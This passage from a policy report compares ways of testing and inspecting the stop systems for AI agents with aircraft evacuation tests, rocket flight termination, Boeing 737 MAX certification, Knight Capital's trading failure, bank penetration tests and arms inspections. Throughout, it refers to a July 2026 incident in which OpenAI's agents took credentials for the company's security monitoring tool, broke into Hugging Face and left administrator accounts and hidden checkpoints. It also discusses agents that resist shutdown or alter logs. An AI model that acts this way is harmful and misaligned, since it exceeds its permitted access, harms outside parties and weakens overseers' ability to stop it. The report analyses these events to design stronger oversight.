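The evacuation clock also leaves out the time needed to notice a fire and the captain's decision to evacuate, because it starts with a signal to a crew who are waiting for one. It measures only the execution part of stop time. If an inspector had timed OpenAI's response in July 2026 this way, the clock would have started at 17:37 on 19 July, and the previous eight and a half days would not have counted. A time limit for AI should therefore run from the first simulated harmful action.

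With that change, most of the conditions carry over to AI:

| Evacuation test | Test of stopping AI agents |
|---|---|
| The authorities block half the exits without telling anyone on board | Inspectors disable one of the stop commands, or make a manager unreachable, without telling the staff |
| An average crew from an airline | Responders from the normal duty roster |
| No rehearsal | No advance notice of the scenario |
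| Every seat filled | As many agents as the developer wants to run |
| The clock stops when the last person reaches the ground | The clock stops when someone confirms that the last agent has stopped |

A developer would probably object most to testing at full scale, the equivalent of filling every seat, because a large test uses a lot of computing power. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the run that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and stopping 100 agents in a test would have been poor evidence that it could stop so many. A regulator could borrow the aviation rule and let a developer run only as many agents at once as it has shown it can stop within the time limit. Developers that wanted to run more would have a reason to ask for a harder test, as Airbus did.

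### Destroying a rocket that leaves its course

Most large rockets carry a flight termination system to bring them down before they can reach a town if they veer off course. It typically uses explosive charges to break open the fuel tanks. The system has its own batteries, wiring and receivers or sensors, because a fault in the rocket's main computer or power supply could send the rocket off course and also disable any equipment that relied on the faulty part.

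At American government launch sites, a safety officer has traditionally followed the rocket's track and had the authority to fire the charges by radio command. The officer works for the launch site, so the company that owns the expensive rocket doesn't decide whether to destroy it. Many newer rockets instead carry an autonomous system, in which an onboard computer compares the rocket's position with limits that engineers set before launch and fires the charges if the rocket crosses them.

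AI developers generally lack this separation. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, which put part of the company's defences within reach of the agents being monitored. A separate stop path would have its own accounts, network connection and logs, and no agent or ordinary engineer could change it. The developer could also give the decision to stop to someone on shift who does not report to the team whose training run or product would be stopped.

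### What 0.999 reliability means

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires an analysis showing that each flight termination system has a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95% confidence level. This means engineers must be 95% confident that the system would fail no more than once in 1,000 uses.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same figure separately for the ground equipment that sends the command. That equipment includes the switches, software, transmitters and power supply, and even the air conditioning if the rest depends on it. If the onboard and ground systems each just meet the standard and fail independently of each other, the whole chain works with a probability of

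0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

or about one failure in 500 commands.

Showing this by blowing up rockets would take about 3,000 successes in a row, which no company could manage, so engineers test the parts instead. They shake and heat components more than a flight would, and fire some of the explosives from each batch. They then combine the results in a mathematical model of the whole system.

Suppose a rocket has two complete sets of receivers and charges, either of which can destroy it, and each set fails 3% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that both sets fail is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, so the system's reliability is 0.9991. But if a shared fault, such as a software error, also disables both sets in one flight out of 500, the reliability falls to 0.998 × 0.9991, or about 0.997, which is below the standard.

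The rules therefore require engineers to look for shared faults. In a single-failure-point analysis, they check whether the failure of any one part could disable the whole system. In a sneak-circuit analysis, they look for unintended electrical paths that might block a command or set off the charges by accident. An inspector at an AI developer could do the first kind of analysis on paper. For example, if the developer's two stop commands both depend on the same login service, an agent that takes over that service disables both.

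A predicted reliability would mean less for AI than for rockets. A rocket's reliability is calculated on the assumption that parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. An agent that interferes with a stop command would not do so at random, and it might attack both commands at once. Figures like 0.999 would cover ordinary faults, such as a crashed server or a script that no longer works, and inspectors would have to test for interference separately. But a developer can stop test copies every night at little cost, so it can learn much more from trials of the complete system than a rocket company can.

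Under newer FAA rules described in the Federal Register (2025), how reliable a rocket's safety system must be depends on the average number of casualties that a foreseeable failure would cause in areas the launch company does not control. Above 0.01 casualties per failure, a company that relies on destroying the rocket to protect the public needs a "highly reliable" system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding standard applies. Under that standard, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, no credible fault may add to the risk to the public.

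Grading the requirement by possible harm would also make sense for AI, since a small customer service model does not need the same stop system as an agent trained to break into computers. Rocket engineers can calculate where debris will fall and look up how many people live there, but no one can yet make an equivalent estimate for a group of agents. A regulator would have to use rougher measures, such as whether the agents can reach the internet and what a model has been able to do in tests.

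### Starship's late breakup

SpaceX launched its Starship rocket on a test flight from Texas on 20 April 2023. The rocket left its planned path, and its autonomous system issued a destruct command. In a letter to the company, the FAA (2023) wrote that Starship broke up only after "an unexpected delay". SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the delay at nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023). The rocket was destroyed about four minutes into the flight, MyRGV reported.

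The system detected the problem and sent the command, but the command took too long to work. Anyone checking only whether the command was sent would have counted this as a success. A reliability figure can hide the same problem because it measures how often a system works, not how quickly. A standard for AI needs to specify both reliability and speed, for example that all agents stop within ten minutes in at least 99% of tests.

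The FAA required SpaceX to investigate the flight and oversaw the investigation. NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, were observers. SpaceX finished its report in August, and the FAA accepted the causes it identified. The report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX told SpaceNews that it had made the system more reliable.

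A company that investigates its own accident may overlook causes that embarrass it, and the FAA relied on SpaceX for much of what it knew. But the licence covered only one launch. The FAA (2023) announced that SpaceX had to carry out every corrective action that affected public safety and obtain a change to its licence before flying again. Starship's second flight, in November 2023, also ended in an explosion. Fortune (2024) reported that after another investigation led by SpaceX, the FAA ordered 17 more corrective actions before a third launch.

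No American regulator had comparable power over OpenAI in July 2026, when the company restarted its tests without needing outside approval. An AI regulator could approve one large run at a time and withhold approval for the next until the developer had shown that it had fixed whatever went wrong.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, and Boeing's own employees had done most of the checking on the agency's behalf.

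*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest public account of how this happened. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, it can authorise a company to do this work, and the company then appoints some of its employees as authorised representatives. They examine designs and test results and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether these meet the rules. Boeing had about 1,500 such representatives. The FAA is meant to have its own engineers review new and safety-critical features.

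There are good arguments for delegation. Aircraft are too complicated for a government agency to check every part, and a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in an accident.

In practice, however, Boeing's representatives also answered to Boeing, which paid and supervised them. Under an earlier system, an engineer acting for the FAA dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. After 2005, the representatives communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. As a result, the FAA received fewer questions but also heard less about the representatives' concerns.

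The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. In 2013 Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it was responsible for 79 of 91, or 87%. The work that the FAA first kept and later passed to Boeing included safety documents on MCAS. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and each engineer had more than 60 representatives to oversee.

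### Pressure and missing information

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff they did not consider such pressure a significant problem. But an international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA also found signs of undue pressure.

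A penalty the year before the survey had not solved the problem. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle earlier enforcement cases, and the FAA made it promise that the two most senior people in its representative programme would not advocate for the company.

The committee's staff documented four matters on which representatives failed to keep the FAA properly informed:

- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's records show a concern that calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
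- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume four seconds.
- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues found no real violation of the requirements, and the concern stayed inside Boeing.
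- In 2017 a representative knew that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing was delivering.

Boeing disputes part of the first case, pointing out that the meeting agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the same record shows that the name was to be used only internally. The committee's staff acknowledge that some of these omissions broke no rule. For example, nothing specifically required the representatives to pass on the simulator result, even though it contradicted an assumption on which the aircraft's safety depended, so a duty to report violations would not have revealed it.

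The FAA also failed to share information between its own groups. Its test pilots knew in 2016 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the group that handled pilot training did not. At around the same time, that group agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Ten years later, OpenAI's teams similarly failed to share what they knew about the agents' message board.

The FAA's inspections of the representative programme did not make up for these gaps. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned the agency that checks after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. Unions have an interest in protecting engineers' jobs, but the FAA approved the 737 MAX a month later without understanding MCAS.

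### Reforms and their use for AI

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gives the FAA a say in who becomes a representative at a large manufacturer, protects representatives from interference by their managers and lets them communicate directly with FAA advisers. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates work on critical systems. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for safety assessments of systems such as flight controls.

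The law did not make the representatives fully independent. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised their management and improved matters, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through their pay.

An AI regulator would be strongly tempted to delegate, because the Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget and the people who best understand a developer's systems already work for the developer. Some delegation is probably unavoidable, and it would do little harm in routine work such as updating the list of cloud contracts. But the regulator's own staff, or a body that the developer cannot dismiss, should run and time the test of the stop system. If the developer's staff ran it, an engineer who found that a shutdown took three hours might have to report this against the wishes of a manager who wanted to launch a product.

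The simulator result suggests a broader reporting rule, under which developers would report any test that contradicts an assumption behind a safety claim, even if it reveals no violation. For example, if a developer claims that its on-call staff will respond to a severe alert within 30 minutes, but they take 75 minutes in an internal exercise, the developer should report that result to the inspector.

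## Banks and trading firms: kill functions, staged attacks and resident examiners

Trading firms run software that buys and sells shares thousands of times a second without a person approving each order. A fault in the code can do most of its damage before anyone works out what is wrong, which makes finance the closest older parallel to AI agents. Regulators have written rules for stopping such software, and European regulators also require banks to hire people to attack their live systems.

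### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because faulty code traded for about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

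Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders, and no second technician checked. The eighth server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the program, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

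From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the error description "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits or send alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Several sources fed positions into the account, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones were coming from.

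An automatic block would have kept Knight's unwanted positions much smaller. They grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, and at that average rate they would have passed the account's limit within one second. That limit may have been too tight for ordinary business, but a block set at a hundred times the limit would still have stopped the orders in under a minute and a half. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had one for some strategies of one trading group.

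Instead, Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight therefore spent most of its stop time deciding what to do. Staff saw that something was badly wrong when the market opened, and they could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. An AI developer's engineers will also want to find the bug first. An inspector could ask for a written rule requiring them to stop the agents before diagnosing the problem, and then ask the engineers on duty whether they know about it.

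### A certificate signed five months earlier

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight's chief executive certified in March 2012 that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, a weaker claim than that its controls did comply. The weaker wording was a drafting mistake that he did not notice, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. The wording made little difference, because a correctly worded certificate would have been false.

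Knight's reviews had a more serious flaw. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk generated price quotes from leftover test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. An AI inspector who only tests the safeguards on a developer's list could similarly fail to notice that a necessary safeguard is missing.

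Regulators can examine a broker's controls, and the rule requires a written description of them partly for that purpose. But the main checks under the rule are the firm's own reviews and its chief executive's signature. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the agency brought under the rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times as large, so a broker's strongest reason to have a working stop is the money it could lose. AI developers have less of this incentive because much of the harm can fall on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

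The settlement also required Knight to hire an outside consultant to review its software and controls, including its plans for responding to incidents. Knight chose and paid the consultant, but SEC staff could object to the choice. The consultant had access to files and staff, and had to deliver the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. Simultaneous delivery would also be useful in AI inspections, because it prevents a company from softening the findings before the regulator reads them. OpenAI, by contrast, commented on drafts of the METR and Redwood report for three weeks.

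### Europe's kill function

European Union rules that took effect in 2018, and that Britain kept after Brexit, require a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Its compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it.

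Exchanges must have their own kill function so they can cancel a member's orders if the member's systems fail. A cloud provider could similarly stop an AI developer's models if the developer cannot do so itself.

The firm assesses its trading systems and controls every year. Its risk managers write a validation report with help from technical staff, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, and senior managers approve it. The firm must correct any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, it tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

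The volume requirement is worth copying for AI, like the full cabin in an evacuation test. But everyone in this chain works for the firm. Although a regulator can ask for the report, the rules do not require an outsider to operate or time the kill function. Knight's compliance department also reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the American rule.

### Hired attackers inside live banks

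European supervisors go much further when they check banks' defences against hackers. In a threat-led penetration test, experts attack a bank's live systems with the methods of real criminals or hostile states, and most of the bank's security staff do not know it is a test. Britain has run such tests since 2014 under its CBEST scheme, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes how they work. The EU requires them under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details.

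| | EU tests under DORA | British CBEST tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scenarios | The bank's test leader picks at least three from an outside intelligence company's proposals, and the authority approves the report containing them | An outside intelligence company writes them, the bank approves them and the regulator reviews them |
| Who attacks | Outside testers, or in some cases the bank's own staff | An accredited outside company that the bank hires |
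| Who at the bank knows | A small control team and the board | A small control group of senior staff |
| Length of the attack phase | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| How often | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | When the regulator asks, after some incidents, or at the bank's request |

DORA sets the three-year interval, as reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). The most significant banks must always use outside attackers, according to FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator. Other institutions that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test.

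Because an attack on live systems could interrupt payments or damage data, the EU rules require the bank to assess the risks beforehand, including the risk to the wider financial system. The testers must report at least weekly, and the bank's test leader can suspend the test. The testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical service, and afterwards they must remove their malware and delete any passwords they captured. In Britain, testers may also stop once they reach a point from which they could launch a destructive attack.

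If the attackers cannot get past the bank's outer defences in the time available, the control team may give them access to an internal network so that they can test the next layer. An AI inspector could use the same method when a test agent fails to leave its sealed network. Staff would open one barrier, then check whether the next one held and whether anybody noticed.

### What the tests can and cannot show

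The bank pays the attackers, so it could pressure them to report a good result. The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* therefore requires the attackers to tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of warning its security team, leaving weak systems out of the test or pressing for a favourable report. The bank must also report attackers who manipulate the process. Attackers may lose a customer by reporting it, so the requirement works better as a deterrent than as a reliable source of complaints. The Bank of England also encourages banks to change providers between tests, and asks for an explanation when they do not.

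Secrecy makes the results more realistic, but the test cannot be kept secret from everyone. The British control group, which knows about the test, consists of senior people at the top of the chain for security incidents, partly because someone has to prevent a false alarm from spreading. The same people would decide whether to shut down a major service in a real attack, so the test cannot show how long they would hesitate. A similar test of an AI developer would measure how quickly engineers noticed an escape, but testing the executives' decision would require a separate exercise.

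Neither scheme gives the bank a grade. After an EU test, the attackers and defenders replay the attack together, and the bank submits a plan to fix the weaknesses found. The authority then issues an attestation listing the dates, the services tested and whether the bank used its own staff as attackers. The attestation does not have to include whether the attackers succeeded. Another regulator can tell from it that a proper test took place, but would have to read the findings to learn how well the bank did.

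British supervisors publish the general lessons. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers succeeded with 469 separate tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords and passwords stored in spreadsheets. Some banks had poorly tuned monitoring, which made them less able to notice an attack early. The tests found these weaknesses in companies that are among the most closely supervised in Britain, more than ten years after CBEST began.

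The findings could mean that the tests have failed to improve banks, or that determined attackers nearly always find something. Without comparable figures from the early years, nobody can say how much each explains them. But the tests clearly find faults that banks had not corrected on their own. In the United States, regulators encourage tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. These exercises are unlikely to reveal faults such as a password stored in a spreadsheet.

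The main obstacle to copying the schemes for AI is that they are slow. A CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Findings about one model's containment probably wouldn't be useful a year later, though findings about the company's network and security staff could be.

### Examiners who saw the problems of 2023

Large American banks have examiners assigned to them year-round. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept some of its examiners in offices at the largest ones, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at reactors.

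Federal law lets these examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can also show its regulator confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else, which removes a common reason for refusing to share it. An AI law could include the same protection, which would matter because a developer's lawyers often oversee incident investigations. However, the examiners' ratings are confidential, so depositors usually cannot tell that a bank is in trouble.

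Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although its supervisors had known about many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct, published that April, found that examiners had told the bank in November 2021 that it was not properly managing its liquidity, meaning its ability to repay depositors on demand. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners also noted weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022.

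Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but had not finished it when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reviewed its own supervision of Signature and likewise found that it could have acted sooner. It also had too few examiners.

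The Federal Reserve's review attributed the delay partly to a policy change that had led supervisors to collect more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who wrote the review, was in charge of supervision and was criticising choices made under his predecessor, so others may weigh the causes differently, though the dates of the warnings are harder to dispute.

The examiners already had the information, so more access would not have solved this problem. An AI inspectorate could instead attach deadlines to its findings. For example, if a developer had not repaired a faulty stop command within 30 days, it would have to run fewer agents until it did. But inspectors may hesitate to record a fault if doing so automatically costs the company money, and the company will contest more findings. It would be sensible to reserve automatic limits for a few faults that anyone can verify, such as a stop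 command that failed in a timed test.

### Cancelled orders and completed trades

A kill function cancels orders that are still waiting to be filled. Completed trades stand unless an exchange annuls them as obvious errors, which is rare. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and those positions caused its loss. Stopping an AI agent also leaves the effects of its past actions in place, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's responders had to remove in July 2026.

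Knight could find out what it had done because the exchange and the other party to each trade keep their own records, which let a broker reconstruct its position even if its own monitoring has failed. An AI agent's actions can be harder to reconstruct. They may be scattered across the systems of many companies that keep different logs or none, and the agent may have altered some of those logs. A developer needs a record of its agents' actions on outside systems that the agents cannot change, and an inspector should ask to see it before testing how fast the agents stop.

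A sudden stop can also cause harm. A trading firm often buys one asset and sells another to balance the risk, so cancelling the second order after completing the first leaves it exposed. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through a database update may leave the database unusable. Inspectors would learn little about this from stopping idle agents, so they should test agents that are in the middle of realistic work.

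Trading firms also have the advantage that their orders reach an exchange through a small number of registered connections, which either side can cut or limit. Agents with internet access can act through any website or service that accepts their credentials. A developer could come closer to the trading arrangement by sending all its agents' outside traffic through one gateway, with automatic limits that a separate team controls. The gateway would slow some work down and become a target, but it would let an inspector measure in one place what gets out after the stop command.

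Power Peg also could not resist being stopped, whereas an AI agent might. The European volume test would not reveal such resistance, because it puts the controls under heavy load without anyone trying to defeat them. In a bank test, hired attackers try to defeat the controls and change their methods when the first ones fail.

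## Arms inspectors and high-containment laboratories: access to secret sites

A national bank has to open all its books to its examiners, but few governments would give arms inspectors such full access, because a chemical plant holds trade secrets and an army base holds military ones. Arms treaties therefore contain detailed rules on what inspectors may see, and AI developers, whose weights and training methods are worth stealing, will want similar rules. A leak from a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens can go unreported because the people who caused it did not notice, a difficulty familiar from July 2026.

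### How inspectors check declared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation based in Vienna and funded by its member governments, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material to it.

The checks begin with bookkeeping. Each facility records what it holds, receives and ships, and inspectors compare these records with the state's reports and with their own measurements. The basic sum is

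material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, or the scales may be slightly off. Small differences are normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids. If the plant processes 800 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

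Solid items such as fuel assemblies are easier to verify because inspectors can count them. But a state could replace stolen items with dummies, or borrow material from another site until the inspectors leave. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists both as concealment methods. Inspectors therefore also measure a random selection of items.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives 90% as a "high" probability of detection and 20% as a "low" one. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each meant to contain 1 kg of plutonium, and someone has emptied eight of them. An inspector who measures 25 containers at random has a 91% chance of finding at least one that is empty, compared with 22% for an inspector who measures three. The agency also limits false alarms, usually to 5% or less, because staff have to investigate every discrepancy.

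Seals and cameras monitor a site between inspections. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not lock it, and inspectors don't have to measure the contents again if the seal is intact. Cameras record movements in places such as storage ponds, and their housings show whether anyone has tampered with them. Under the IAEA's 2001 Safeguards Glossary, a lost seal or a refusal to admit an inspector can count as an anomaly even when no material is known to be missing. An AI inspectorate could treat missing logs the same way, so that a developer would gain nothing by losing them.

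Inspectors also send small samples of material to laboratories for exact analysis. They wipe surfaces too, because a few stray particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than declared.

At certain nuclear fuel factories, the operator regularly enters its stock and shipments in a record that it cannot change afterwards. Inspectors arrive at random and at short notice to compare the record with what is there, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them. A developer could file its list of running model copies in the same way.

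### Inspection intervals and the time needed to build a weapon

The IAEA has based the frequency of inspections on what it calls the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised the process and made the other components. It leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

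The other part of the rule is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The quantities and conversion times below appear in both editions of the glossary, and the detection goals are from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
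| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Irradiated fuel gets a longer interval because it is dangerously radioactive, and a state would have to extract the plutonium chemically before using it.

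Under this rule, a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making it into bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. The rule's quantities are also open to argument, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA says its figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

If a state accepts wider inspections and the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activity, the agency may reduce its checks at some facilities. The agency now writes a plan for each state that takes into account its nuclear industry, the quality of its own controls and how well it has cooperated.

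Inspections of AI developers could also follow the principle that inspectors should visit often enough to discover a problem before it becomes a disaster. But no schedule of visits could catch an attack that spreads within hours, as the one on Hugging Face did, so inspectors could only check whether the developer's own monitoring would catch one.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

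The earlier inspectors had determined whether the declared material was still there, as they were asked to do. This tested the correctness of a state's declaration, but counting the declared items more carefully does not help determine its completeness, meaning whether the state has declared everything.

Accurate accounting did not guarantee that declared nuclear material was safe from diversion. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel. It hoped to use the uranium before inspectors could respond, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

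In 1993 the IAEA started a reform programme to verify that states' declarations were both correct and complete. It could introduce some measures under its existing agreements, including wipe samples at places inspectors already visited, but it needed new legal authority from each state for others, such as access to more sites and information. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model for agreements granting that authority. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) judge that the changes after 1991 were the most significant in the history of the safeguards system and changed its whole approach to verification.

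The IAEA's findings about each state still depend on what that state has accepted. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, for 2024, the agency concluded that safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use. For the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covered only material in selected facilities and allowed for lawful withdrawals of material from inspection. Neither conclusion means that any of these countries has no weapons programme, and all eight have or are widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Readers could misunderstand an AI inspector's certificate in the same way if they overlooked its scope.

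Incomplete declarations remain a problem in chemical disarmament. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, but inspectors came to doubt that the declaration was complete. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The team had the support of the new Syrian authorities, who had replaced the government that made the declaration. Syria amended the declaration on 15 June, but 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still open two weeks later, according to the human rights group SNHR.

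The inspectors had good reason to doubt the old declaration for years, but they did not know where the munitions were. OpenAI's staff had similar trouble finding the last checkpoint in July, even in their own company's systems. An outside inspector would need independent ways of finding undeclared copies.

### The timetable of a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for inspecting a secret site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared facilities. If one member state suspects another of breaking the treaty, it can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not.

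A state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must describe the suspected violation and the information behind it. The 41-state Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can block a request as frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing or the accused state, though the accuser may send an observer.

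The treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) sets these limits. "Arrival" means the team's arrival at the airport or other point of entry.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| State starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
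| State accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one | 24 hours after arrival |
| State brings the team to the boundary | 36 hours after arrival |
| Negotiations over the boundary end | 72 hours after the team reaches it |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours of inspection, unless the state agrees to more |

A state that uses all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors outside for five days after the minimum notice. Facilities already declared to the OPCW get much less time, and for most of them the briefing before entry is limited to three hours.

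During the delay, the inspectors may photograph and film the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. These measures suit chemical weapons because a production plant is hard to clean in five days and its reactors are hard to remove unseen.

They would be much less effective at an AI company, whose engineers could shut down a set of agents or delete a log within minutes of receiving notice. The treaty also exempts people and private cars leaving the site from inspection, and a model's weights may fit on a drive in someone's bag. Inspectors at an AI company would need either to arrive unannounced or to have access to logs that the developer could not erase.

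### What a site may hide and what it must offer instead

Inside the boundary, the inspectors and the state negotiate access to each place, a process called managed access. The state must allow as much access as it can, but it may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to testing for particular banned chemicals or their breakdown products, which protects commercial recipes. If a site has many sensitive buildings, the state can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random to inspect. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

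A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The state decides how much to reveal, which weakens this duty, but it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they received and how well it let them do their job, so readers can tell a site without violations from one the inspectors barely saw.

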